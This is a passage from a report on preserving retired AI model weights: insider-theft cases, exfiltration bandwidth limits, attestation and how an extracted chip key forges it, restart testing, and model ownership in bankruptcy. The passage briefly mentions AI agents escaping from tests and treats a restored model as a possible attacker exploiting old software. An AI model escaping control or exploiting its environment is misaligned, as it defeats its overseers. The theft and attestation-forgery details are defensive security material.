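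A developer that expects a lawsuit also has to preserve relevant data, so its lawyers should approve any deletion of an archived model. If the developer receives an order, the lawyers should check who issued it and what it covers, then propose the narrowest access in the table that satisfies it. The order should state who may enter, what they may take out and when any copy will be destroyed.

### When approved people steal

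Locks and passwords don't stop someone the developer has let in. In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of trade-secret theft. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes his theft of thousands of pages about Google's AI technology.

Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on 20 August the judge threw out part of the verdict. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld the trade-secret convictions, and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the sentence as a day less than one year in prison,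 with nearly $190,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that Ding is appealing.

Ding was disorganized, but he still stole thousands of pages from Google, one of the world's most capable technology companies. According to the 2024 indictment, he copied material into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The indictment also alleges that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China. A badge log records only where the badge was, so an archive also needs someone at the door who checks faces.

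The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge of intercepting or trying to intercept conversations. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports the allegation that the engineer hid a recorder inside toilet paper behind a television in an executive meeting room. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). Whatever the verdict, staff should search a secure room before and after each visit, and nobody should say a PIN or safe combination aloud there.

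Neither case involved weights, and two cases can't establish how often such thefts occur. A rough calculation still shows why vetting is not enough. Suppose an archive admits 40 visitors a year, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying to steal a model. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or 70%. If other controls stop 99% of attempts, the chance of a successful theft falls to about 1.2%. That is within the sample threat model's 3% limit but uses about 40% of it.

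| Control | How to apply it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | The archivist and someone from another department must both approve each visit and each release of results | One of them signs without reading |
| Time limit | The computer shuts down at a set hour and erases the weights from memory | Staff extend every session on request |
| Log that the visitor cannot edit | A one-way link sends every login, command and byte count to a computer that another team runs | Nobody reads the log |
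| Limit on outgoing data | All results leave through one slow link with a counter | The visitor photographs a screen or carries out a drive |

Staff who accompany visitors should work under the same rules, because they visit far more often than anyone else.

### How long 2 TB takes to leave

A two-terabyte model contains 16 trillion bits, and the time needed to copy it is that number divided by the speed of the outgoing link in bits per second. The last column assumes that a visitor uses the link at full speed for five eight-hour days.

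| Speed limit | Time to copy 2 TB | Amount that could leave during the visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | The whole model |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 1.8 TB, or 90% |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 18 GB, or 0.9% |
| 10 kilobits per second | 51 years | 180 MB, or 0.009% |

A thief can shorten these times by quantizing the model. At four bits per weight instead of 16, it shrinks to 500 GB and usually works almost as well. At 1 megabit per second, the smaller version takes 46 days of continuous transfer, or 28 five-day visits. Several visitors could share the work, or an intruder could misuse the link during visits by honest people. The archivist should therefore keep a running total of the data sent out for each model across all visits, as well as a limit for each visitor.

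At 50 MB per visit, removing the compressed model would take 10,000 visits. That allowance is enough for most research, since 10,000 answers of 2 KB each take up only 20 MB. The link should enforce the speed limit in hardware, because an intruder who controls the computer can change a software setting. Stolen weights hidden inside innocent-looking results still count toward the limit.

Instructions for making a weapon would easily fit within the allowance, so someone has to read the results of risky experiments before releasing them. The data key would also fit, so staff should erase it as soon as they have decrypted the model and before the visitor's program starts.

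### Confidential computing

Sometimes the model has to run on someone else's computer. A government laboratory may want to test it with classified questions that the developer must not see, while the developer doesn't want the laboratory to copy the weights. Confidential computing is meant to solve this problem. In a paper on using it to run AI models, Anthropic quotes an industry group that defines it as protecting data in use by computing in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". Such an environment is a sealed area of a chip whose contents the computer's owner should not be able to read.

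"Attested" means that the chip produces cryptographic evidence of which hardware and software are running. The chip signs this evidence with a private key stored inside it, and the manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. A remote developer can check the signature before sending the chip anything secret.

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, that applies this idea to model weights. Unlike an archive's manifest, it sets the conditions under which a server called a key broker may release a decryption key. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes the exchange, which in an archive would work like this:

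1. The developer encrypts the weights, signs a statement of the hardware and software it will accept, and sends the encrypted files to the laboratory.
2. The laboratory starts the approved software in the sealed area of its chip. The software asks the key broker for a challenge, a number that the broker will accept only once.
3. The processor, and the graphics processor if the developer requires it, signs a statement containing the challenge, a measurement of the running software and a new public key called the transport key. The measurement is essentially a hash of that software.
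4. The broker checks that the signatures are valid and that a chain of certificates connects them to the manufacturer. It also checks that nobody has revoked the certificates, that the challenge is fresh and that the measurement matches the developer's conditions.
5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the data key with the transport key and sends it. Only the software that created the transport key should be able to decrypt it. If anything fails to match, the broker sends nothing.

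The challenge stops a thief from reusing an old statement, and the transport key stops a thief from reading the data key in transit. The developer can withdraw permission later. The broker will then refuse the next request, but it cannot recover weights that someone has already extracted.

OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and on servers with AMD and Intel chips. The public demonstration tests much less, because it runs the broker and the protected software in one ordinary Python program, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying checks use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of graphics processors. Passing them shows that the code follows its own rules, but a developer still has to test the real exchange on the machine it plans to use, including whether the broker refuses altered software and revoked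 chips.

### Why an extracted key defeats the check

The arrangement depends on the signing key staying inside the chip. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes two attacks from autumn 2025 that broke this assumption. In WireTap, researchers with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment obtained the signing key of Intel's SGX system in under 45 minutes. They then forged statements that Intel's checking software accepted. TEE.fail extended the attack to newer memory and to TDX, Intel's more recent system, at the same cost.

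Suppose a dishonest technician at the laboratory has extracted such a key. On an ordinary computer, he asks the broker for a challenge. He then writes a statement containing the challenge, the measurement of the approved software and his own transport key, and signs it with the stolen key. The certificates are genuine, the signature is valid, the challenge is fresh, and nobody has revoked the chip because nobody knows about the theft. The broker therefore sends him the data key, and he decrypts the weights outside any sealed area.

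Pogorelec notes that no one can tell from a valid signature whether it was made with an authorized key or one that an attacker has extracted, and that OPAQUE doesn't claim to have solved this problem. Better checks by the broker would not help, because the forged statement contains exactly what a real one would.

Attestation also becomes weaker as its cryptography ages. Intel's attestation signatures use P-256, the elliptic curve at the center of the suspicions about December's undisclosed discoveries. Someone who learns to forge P-256 signatures could fake an attestation without touching the chip. If the transport key relies on an elliptic curve, the broker's reply is also exposed to "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks. A developer that uses attestation for an archived model should require a post-quantum transport key and re-encrypt the archived copy under a new data key after the visit.

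The WireTap paper recommended that networks stop admitting arbitrary machines based on attestation alone. An archive should likewise accept only specific chips, listed by serial number, in a building where guards and cameras can stop anyone from opening the server. Attestation can then reveal that someone has installed the wrong software. It cannot replace trust in the people who control the building, so the most dangerous models should stay on the developer's premises.

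### An access request from start to finish

In this invented example, three university researchers want to know whether a model retired eight years ago could detect when it was being tested. They plan to give it 10,000 texts of 500 tokens each and study the activations of one layer. At 20 KB per token, the activations will take up 100 GB.

1. **Application, day 1.** The researchers name the model, their question, their method, everyone who will take part and the results they want to take away. They ask for a copy of the weights.
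2. **Choice of access, days 2–10.** The archivist offers the remote environment instead, since the method is fixed in advance. The 100 GB of activations will stay inside. The researchers may take out 50 MB of tables, charts and a finished detector.
3. **Checks on people, days 5–20.** Staff confirm the researchers' identities, employers and sources of funding. Each researcher signs an agreement covering security, publication and the right to appeal.
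4. **Approval, day 21.** The archivist and a security manager from another department approve the request separately. If either refuses, the researchers get written reasons and can go to the outside panel.
5. **Rehearsal, days 22–40.** The researchers debug their program on a small public model, so that they don't waste time while the archived weights are exposed.
6. **Opening, day 41.** Custodians activate the HSM, which releases the data key for this model only. Staff decrypt the weights on a computer without a network connection, compare the hashes with the manifest and erase the key from the computer's memory.
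7. **Session, days 41–45.** Staff run the program and send the researchers short error messages, which count toward the 50 MB. The log goes to another team's computer. On the second day the program tries to read the weight files directly, which the application didn't mention. Staff stop it, and the researchers explain that they left in a line from the rehearsal. They correct it, and both approvers agree to continue.
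8. **Release of results, day 45.** Two employees read the output and find 38 MB of tables and charts and the 20 KB detector. It leaves through a link limited to 100 kilobits per second, which takes about 51 minutes.
9. **Closing, day 45.** The computer shuts down at six in the evening. Staff wipe its memory and drives, cancel the researchers' accounts and compare the link's byte count with the size of the approved files. If the count is higher than the approved files, error messages and transmission overhead can explain, they treat the difference as a possible theft.
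10. **Record, day 46.** The archivist adds the visit to the model's permanent log, including the stopped program and the total amount of data that has ever left. The researchers keep their results, and the archive keeps their program in case someone wants to repeat the experiment in 20 years.

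## Keeping old models runnable as hardware and software change

The researchers in the invented example could question an eight-year-old model only because its software still ran. Intact weights don't guarantee working software, and even working software may not reproduce the model that customers knew. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) mentions two cases in which the surrounding software probably changed a model's behavior. Some companies' deployments of the published model Kimi K2 matched a reference version only 61–72% on rough measures of tool use. A bug in Anthropic's serving software sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions and went unnoticed for weeks.

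### What to store beside the weights

Dvorackova (2026) argues in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* that AI systems are hard to reproduce partly because of the data, configurations and policies around the model.

| Item | Why the model needs it | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and inference code | Specifies the calculations to perform with the weights | Later libraries rename or remove functions that it calls |
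| Tokenizer and prompt template | Convert text into the numbers the model learned to read | The template may insert changing details, such as the date |
| Number format and compression settings | Tell the software how to read the bytes | New chips may not support the format |
| System prompts and sampling settings | Shape the model's tone, rules and choice of words | They may refer to tools that no longer exist |
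| Safety filters | Screen questions and answers, often with separate models | Another team may replace or delete them |
| Libraries, compiler and operating system | Run the inference code | Download sites remove old versions |
| Drivers and firmware | Control the chips | New operating systems reject them |
| Reference inputs with recorded outputs | Show whether the restored model behaves as before | Nobody can create them after the last working machine fails |

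The template for the published model Llama 3.2 normally inserts the date into the system prompt, which can change the model's answers. When *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's answers on different chips, some series of runs lasted past midnight, and up to 37.6% of the answers differed because of the date alone. The archivist should therefore record the exact sequence of tokens the model received, including everything the software added to the user's question.

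The archive needs the software itself, since a list of version numbers is useless once nobody distributes those versions. To check for missing files, staff can install the whole system on a blank computer with no internet connection. If the installer tries to download a file, they add that file to the archive and start again.

### How support for an old chip ends

Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA makes most of those. Inference code usually relies on a library such as PyTorch, which uses NVIDIA's CUDA toolkit, and CUDA relies on a driver that controls the chip. If any of these drops support for a chip, new versions of the software that depends on it may stop working on that chip.

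NVIDIA's *Navigating GPU Architecture Support* explains that CUDA 13 can no longer build programs for Volta, the GPU generation NVIDIA introduced in 2017, or for the two generations before it. Programs built with earlier CUDA versions still run as long as the driver supports the chip, but support for the last driver branch that covers these chips ends in mid-2028.

PyTorch dropped support for NVIDIA's Volta chips in stages. cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network routines, had already dropped them, and PyTorch's *Dropping Volta support from CUDA-12.8 binaries for release 2.11* says that keeping Volta would have prevented cuDNN updates. Release 2.12 kept one older build for Volta owners, according to PyTorch's *Introducing CUDA 13.2 and Deprecating CUDA 12.8 (Release 2.12)*. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) then announced that version 2.14 would be the last with a ready-made Volta build. Owners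 can stay on that version or compile later ones from source code.

Nvidia's Volta GPUs will have had about 11 years from launch to their last driver update. If later generations are supported for as long, a 30-year archive will outlast support for at least two of them. Support for individual library versions ends much sooner. PyTorch dropped CUDA 11.6 about a year after that version's release (*Deprecation of CUDA 11.6 and Python 3.7 Support*, 2023).

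Cloud providers can withdraw a GPU while current software still supports it. PyTorch and CUDA 13 still support NVIDIA's T4, but Google Cloud will withdraw it on 1 August 2027, shutting down any remaining T4 machines and ending customers' access to them. It withdrew the older P100 in September 2026. Moving to a newer GPU involves creating a new machine and reinstalling the drivers and applications, so an archive should never keep its only working setup on a rented machine.

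### Models built for a company's own chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Amazon designs a family called Trainium. Anthropic runs Claude on both, as well as on NVIDIA's GPUs.

Such chips often need closely matched software. Google Cloud's *AI Hypercomputer release notes* for March 2026 list six versions of JAX, a library widely used with TPUs, as supported for Google's Pathways software. All six were less than a year old. Canonical, which publishes the Ubuntu operating system, pairs the fifth and sixth TPU generations with its 2022 release.

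Few of the chips that AI developers design for their own use reach the second-hand market, and the designer may never publish the low-level software that controls them. If the designer scraps its old machines, another organization could have every file but no hardware to run the model on. A developer that uses its own chips should therefore make a second version of the model for hardware that anyone can buy, while it can still compare the two.

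Writing a model in a widely used library makes it easier to run on different chips. DataCentreNews UK reported that Google was previewing direct PyTorch support on TPUs with selected customers. If that works well, developers will be able to write one program for both GPUs and TPUs, though they will still need to test it on each.

### Four ways to keep a model running

| Strategy | What it preserves | Where it breaks |
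|---|---|---|
| Keep the old machines | Exact outputs | Parts fail, and nobody makes replacements |
| Freeze the software in a container | Code, libraries and settings | The driver stays outside the container |
| Emulate the old chips | Their exact arithmetic | It is very slow, and no emulator yet covers a whole model |
| Port the model to current systems | The weights and nearly the same behavior | Rounding changes, and programmers make mistakes |

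A developer can keep an old model runnable by storing the machines it runs on. A 2 TB model needs 25 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each just to hold the weights, so the developer would keep four eight-GPU servers. If 2% of the stored GPUs fail each year, the developer has to start with about 40 to expect 32 working ones after ten years, or 59 to expect the same number after 30 years. It also needs spare power supplies, cables and network switches. Maintaining this stock is manageable for ten years but would be hard to sustain for 30.

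A container packages a program with its libraries and settings. For example, one of NVIDIA's containers fixes the versions of Ubuntu, CUDA and PyTorch. A container still depends on the host computer's GPU driver. To work on a later generation of GPUs, the programs inside must include PTX, an intermediate code that a driver can translate for chips that didn't exist when the programs were built. The archivist should include PTX and also keep the source code, in case future drivers stop translating PTX.

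An emulator is a program that imitates one kind of hardware on another. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) tested how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and add numbers, then reproduced the GPUs' matrix multiplication on an ordinary processor. The results matched to the last bit in all 100,000 random tests.

The emulator took about 50 seconds to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, or roughly 1.4 billion multiplications of individual numbers per second. A trillion-parameter model that uses every weight for every token needs about a trillion such multiplications per token. At that speed, each token would take 12 minutes and a 1,000-token answer more than eight days. The emulator also doesn't cover other makers' chips or attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones.

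If computers became a thousand times faster over 20 years, generating the same token under emulation would take less than a second, so emulation may become practical around the time the old machines fail. But researchers need a working chip to discover how it rounds numbers, so an archive should record the exact GPU model now and have someone measure the chip's arithmetic while it still works.

Engineers can also port the inference code, adapting it to each new generation of chips. This usually makes better use of new hardware than running the old programs unchanged. Engineers should start each port from the original files, because copying the previous port would carry its mistakes forward. They will also need a plain version of the code, without chip-specific optimizations, so that someone in 2050 can see what it calculates.

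For most models, the best plan is to keep a container and a few original machines for about ten years, and to port the model while those machines can still be used to check the result. Emulation is better reserved for settling disputes about exact outputs.

### Why the same weights can give different answers

Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds up to 1,010.

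Different GPUs add numbers in different orders and round differently. Badash and colleagues give a short calculation whose correct answer is about 0.002. An A100 gets 0.002, while an L40S gets 0. Low-precision formats such as bfloat16, which keeps only two or three decimal digits, make such errors larger.

A model's output can also depend on the batch size, which is the number of requests a server handles together, because a GPU may divide up its additions differently for a larger batch. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes asking Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the token with the highest score. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City".

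After engineers made the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, fixing the order increased a smaller model's running time from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (2026) instead has the server generate text quickly, check it against a fixed-order calculation and redo whatever doesn't match. A simpler option for an archive is to run one request at a time.

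An archived model may give different answers on new chips. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the GPU version can alter answers, especially from reasoning models, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of thought. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. The text differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test.

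A token changes when the two leading candidates have nearly equal scores (logits). In bfloat16, changing the GPU typically shifted the gap between them by 0.063. About 1% of positions had a gap below 0.1, so roughly 0.6% had one below 0.063. Half of the shifts widen the gap, so any given token has about a 0.3% chance of changing. The chance of at least one change is then 1 − 0.997²⁰⁰, or 45%, in a 200-token answer, and 95% in a 1,000-token answer. Two undamaged copies of a model running on different chips will therefore usually differ in their long answers.

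Cooper and colleagues largely removed these differences by using 32-bit arithmetic and a fixed order of additions for most of the calculation. Answers matched across all three chips in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, and in the twelfth only one problem differed. Nobody has yet confirmed that the method works across different manufacturers' chips. It suits an archive, which can accept slower answers, but the outputs will differ slightly from those customers saw. Staff should record reference outputs from both the original and the modified calculation before the original machines are retired.

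### Setting a tolerance

A good way to test a restored model is to feed it an answer recorded at retirement and compare its logits at each position with those recorded at the time. Comparing whole answers is a poor test, because one different token can change all the text after it.

Karvonen and colleagues use a similar method to check companies that serve models. They first run the correct model on several acceptable setups to measure harmless variation. Then, for each token the company produced, they subtract its score from that of the checker's highest-scoring token. The difference is zero when the two tokens match, which happens more than 98% of the time. They average the differences over many tokens and compare the average with a threshold.

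In tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect weights compressed to four bits. Detecting eight-bit compression of only the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. Accepting more setups makes the test less sensitive. When the accepted setups included several kinds of GPU, the basic test could not reliably detect a small change in one model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are.

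A limit on the single largest difference would not work well either. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) reports rounding noise at 5,253 positions in one model's output. The noise stayed within 0.375 at 99% of positions and within 0.625 at 99.9%, but the largest value was 1.375. A limit loose enough to accept that value would miss many smaller changes that together indicate a fault.

An archive can count the large differences instead. Suppose staff record 200 answers of 500 tokens each, or 100,000 positions, and about 100 of these positions differ by more than 0.6 on the accepted setups. If the positions are independent, chance typically changes that count by about 10, so a limit of 130 allows for three times the typical variation. Positions within one answer are not fully independent, so staff should repeat the runs with other questions and measure the actual spread.

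Before the model goes into storage, staff should also run versions with deliberate faults, such as four-bit weights or a wrong tokenizer setting, and confirm that each scores above the limit. A restored model that scores 112 in 2050 passes, but if it scores 400, engineers have to find the cause, which may be something harmless like a new kind of chip.

Engineers can use records of a model's activations to find the first layer where the calculation goes wrong. Karvonen and colleagues compress activations into short fingerprints, which let them detect four-bit weights after only two tokens. A fingerprint of 32 two-byte numbers for each of 100,000 positions takes up 6.4 MB per layer, or 640 MB for a model with 100 layers.

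### The restart test

A restart test loads an archived model and checks that its outputs match those recorded at retirement. It can proceed as follows:

1. **Rehearse without the secret weights.** Run a small public model with the same software and compare its outputs with an earlier recording.
2. **Prepare the computer.** Disconnect it from every network and record its chips, driver and container. Set its clock to the date in the reference inputs, which also prevents problems with expired licenses.
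3. **Open the model.** Have the custodians activate the HSM, then decrypt the weights and compare all the hashes with the manifest.
4. **Check the tokenizer.** Convert the reference inputs into tokens. These are whole numbers, so they must match exactly.
5. **Compare the logits.** Feed in the recorded answers one at a time and count the positions outside the tolerance.
6. **Test the complete system.** Add the system prompt and safety filters, then ask questions the model should answer and others it should refuse. Two people compare the responses with the originals.
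7. **Trace any failure.** Use the fingerprints to find the first layer that differs, and repeat the test on an original machine if one still works.
8. **Close the session.** Wipe the memory and drives, and record the results, the time taken and every correction to the instructions.

As in the yearly key drill, someone who did not prepare the archive should run the test from the written instructions.

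### Running software with known flaws

Software preserved unchanged keeps its security flaws. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed that versions up to 2.5.1 could run an attacker's code while loading a malicious weight file, even in a mode meant to prevent this. A container with one of those versions will still have the flaw in 2050, and attackers will have had 25 years to study it. Updating PyTorch would fix the flaw but might change the model's outputs.

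Staff should therefore leave the original container unchanged and isolate the computer that runs it. They should remove its wireless hardware, check all incoming files on a separate modern computer, and send results out only through the slow, monitored link the archive uses for visitors. Storing the weights in a format that contains only numbers, such as safetensors, avoids the particular danger of code hidden in a weight file.

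The restored model could itself be an attacker, like the AI agents that escaped from tests. An old container might have flaws that a capable model learned about in training, so the model should have no tools and no way to run commands during a restart test.

Researchers who need a model for months should use a ported version on supported software, which staff can keep patching. The frozen original can then stay switched off except when someone needs to check the port against it.

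### Claude Opus 3 and other models kept in service

A developer can postpone the problem by keeping a model running. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, its first model to go through the full retirement process it had announced two months earlier. But paying subscribers kept their access, and developers can request access through the API. The company says it intends to approve these requests liberally.

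Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months, after the model expressed a wish in its retirement interview for a place to share its "musings and reflections". Staff review the essays before posting but don't edit them. Anthropic chose Opus 3 because many users and researchers find it unusually compelling, and it has not committed to doing the same for every later model.

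OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it for paying customers within days under pressure from users, and withdrew it again in February 2026.

Neither case tested long-term storage. Opus 3 stayed in service, so Anthropic's engineers could adapt its software as their systems changed, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o while its software was still current. No developer has publicly reported restarting a large commercial model after years in storage. *AI model history is being lost* warns that researchers and historians can no longer use many models that were available only through their developers' services.

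### How often to restart a stored model

Suppose each restart carries a 1-in-10,000 chance that someone steals the decrypted weights. Restarting all 50 models in the sample threat model once a year would mean 1,500 restarts over 30 years and a 14% chance of at least one theft, far above the sample limit of 3%.

Restoring models only on demand avoids most of this exposure and saves a lot of work. It may be enough for a developer that has promised only to keep the files. But if a library turns out to be missing after 20 years, the people who could have replaced it may be gone. One missing library can also disable every model that needs it, however many copies of the weights exist.

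A developer can catch most such problems without opening the secret weights, because the rehearsal with a small public model tests the same chips, drivers and libraries. A reasonable schedule would be:

| When | What to restart |
|---|---|
| Within three months of retirement | Every model, while its engineers and original machines are available |
| Every year | A small public model on each software setup |
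| Every three years | One archived model from each group that shares a setup |
| Before a driver loses support or the last original machines go | One archived model from each affected group, on both the old and new systems |

If the 50 models share five setups, the first and third rows total 100 restarts over 30 years, and the chance of a theft is about 1%. For the tests held every three years, staff should choose models outside the high-risk ten when they can. Restarts before a hardware change add a little more risk, but if staff skip them, they may discover a faulty port only after scrapping the last machine that could have revealed it.

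## When the developer is sold, goes bankrupt or closes

Weights that are intact and runnable still need an owner. Anthropic's pledge lasts at least as long as the company exists, but it can be hard to define when a company stops existing, because a buyer can take over the whole company, merge it into another or buy only the parts it wants.

### What a buyer takes over

| Event | Does the company continue? | Who has the weights | What happens to the promise |
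|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares | Yes, under a new owner | The same company | It still applies, but the new owner can withdraw it |
| Merger into the buyer | No | The buyer | Contracts pass to the buyer, but a promise for the company's "lifetime" has arguably ended |
| Sale of assets | Yes, though often not for long | Whoever bought them | The buyer takes on only the duties it accepts |
| Hiring deal | Yes, with fewer staff | The company, and perhaps a licensee | It still applies, but the people who could carry it out may have left |
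| Reorganization in bankruptcy | Yes | Usually the same company | The company may cancel contracts that support it |
| Liquidation | No | A buyer, or nobody | It ends |

A public pledge is weaker than a contract. Courts usually enforce a promise only if someone gave something in return, and nobody is known to have paid Anthropic to keep its old models. A regulator might treat a broken pledge as deceptive if customers had relied on it, but a fine would not restore deleted weights. A buyer could probably drop the policy by announcing a new one.

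SpaceX announced in February 2026 that it was acquiring xAI (Tamsut, 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*), in the largest acquisition of an AI developer so far. Each xAI share became 0.1433 SpaceX shares, according to SlashGear's *SpaceX Acquires xAI*, and Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Merger Poses Bigger Threat to OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) put the combined value at $1.25 trillion. Elon Musk controlled both companies, so the merger was less disruptive than a sale to an outside buyer would have been. xAI is not known to have promised to preserve its models, and the fate of its unpublished retired weights is not public.

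In a hiring deal, a large company recruits a smaller one's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. Microsoft did this with Inflection AI in March 2024, and Google did it with the chatbot company Character.AI that August. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) gives Google's license fee as $2.7 billion. *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures* reports that about 70 people remained at Character.AI.

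A promise to keep weights for the company's lifetime would have remained in force after either the Inflection or the Character.AI deal, because both companies continued to exist. But the engineers who knew how to restart the old models might have left in the same week as the deal. Neither company is known to have said what it did with its retired weights.

### How US bankruptcy law treats weights

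A US company that cannot pay its debts usually files for bankruptcy under Chapter 11 or Chapter 7. Chapter 11 normally lets the company's managers keep running it while they reorganize or sell it, while Chapter 7 puts a trustee in charge of liquidating it. Either filing creates an estate that contains the company's property. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, 2026) includes model weights among the assets of an AI business, but cautions that the estate gets only the rights the company already had, which may be limited if the company built its model on someone else's.

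The filing also triggers an automatic stay, which stops creditors from seizing property or collecting old debts without the court's permission. A lender cannot take the drives, and a cloud provider normally cannot delete the files over an old unpaid bill. The company still has to pay for storage it uses after the filing.

The stay protects the weights only temporarily. A Chapter 7 trustee must turn the estate into money for creditors, and managers who stay in charge under Chapter 11 must protect creditors' interests too. Preserving a model for future historians doesn't raise money for creditors. If someone offers money for the weights, the trustee will probably sell them. If nobody does, the trustee can abandon them, which means giving up the estate's claim to property that is worth little or costs money to keep. The weights then return to the company, which may have no employees.

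Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code allows a company to sell assets with the court's approval. The law firm Goodwin (2024) explains that the buyer takes them free of earlier claims, including liability for what the seller did. A bidder can also choose which assets to buy. It could buy the newest model and leave the archive behind, or buy the whole archive without accepting any duty to preserve it.

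Section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code allows a bankrupt developer to reject contracts it no longer wants. Suppose a developer rejects a contract with a university to preserve 50 models, and a court values the university's loss at $1 million. The developer no longer has to keep the models, and if ordinary creditors receive 10% of what they are owed, the university gets $100,000.

A license gives the university more protection. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* explains that rejecting a contract breaches it but does not undo it, so a licensee can generally keep the rights it already had. A license to weights that are trade secrets probably qualifies for section 365(n), which specifically protects licensees of intellectual property. But the bankrupt company would not have to keep storing the files, so the university would need its own copy.

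Licenses can also obstruct a sale. According to Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026), a bankrupt company may be unable to transfer a non-exclusive license without the licensor's consent, and in some parts of the United States may be unable to keep one. A buyer might therefore get the weights but not the right to use the software that runs them.

Morgan Lewis found almost no earlier cases to guide the courts. The AI company Builder.ai entered bankruptcy in Delaware in June 2025, but that case mainly concerned alleged fraud and exaggerated claims about its technology. What happened to any weights it owned is not public.

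### The auction of Character.AI's models

Character.AI's bankruptcy is a better test. The company filed under Chapter 11 on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company was valued at $1 billion in 2023 and blamed its failure on high running costs and legal fees.

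On 2 December, Character.ai announced the winning bidders in its bankruptcy auction (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition is to get the brand, apps and AI models for over $32 million in cash and other consideration, including $24.7 million in cash (*Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction*, The News International, 2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for certain assets, including a permanent, non-exclusive license to some of the company's intellectual property. The court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and Character.ai expects to complete both deals around the end of the month. Its announcement does not list the models, so it is unclear whether any retired ones are included.

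The buyer's background was also unclear at first. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Smirks and Pangs was incorporated the day before Character.AI named it as an opening bidder. The judge approved Smirks and Pangs for that role on the condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it, and Character.AI named the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. A promise from a newly formed company gives little protection unless its backer guarantees it.

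The standard contract for the Character.ai sale did not require buyers to look after what they bought. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the contract offered the assets "as is" and included none of the nine conditions that 39 states and the District of Columbia had requested for users' data. A researcher who wanted old models preserved would have had little chance of adding terms to the contract when dozens of attorneys general could not. The court can still add conditions when it approves the sale.

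Bankruptcy can also lead to demands that weights be destroyed. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes the states' request to keep certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, out of the sale. The states cited earlier FTC orders requiring companies to destroy models built with improperly obtained data, including a 2022 order against WW International and its Kurbo program for children. An archive should therefore record what data each model was trained on. Otherwise, a dispute over one model's data could delay the sale or preservation of all of them.

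### What the sale of 23andMe suggests

The genetic-testing company 23andMe, which went bankrupt in March 2025, also held sensitive data that it had promised to protect. Its founder, Anne Wojcicki, set up a nonprofit that bought the business for $305 million. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale on 27 June over the objections of five states (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). An appeals court then refused California's emergency request to halt the sale, according to Paul, Weiss' *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*.

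The nonprofit agreed to keep 23andMe's privacy policy, let customers delete their data at any time and limit future sales. The judge counted these promises in favor of the sale but acknowledged that no court can ensure data will be protected once a sale closes.

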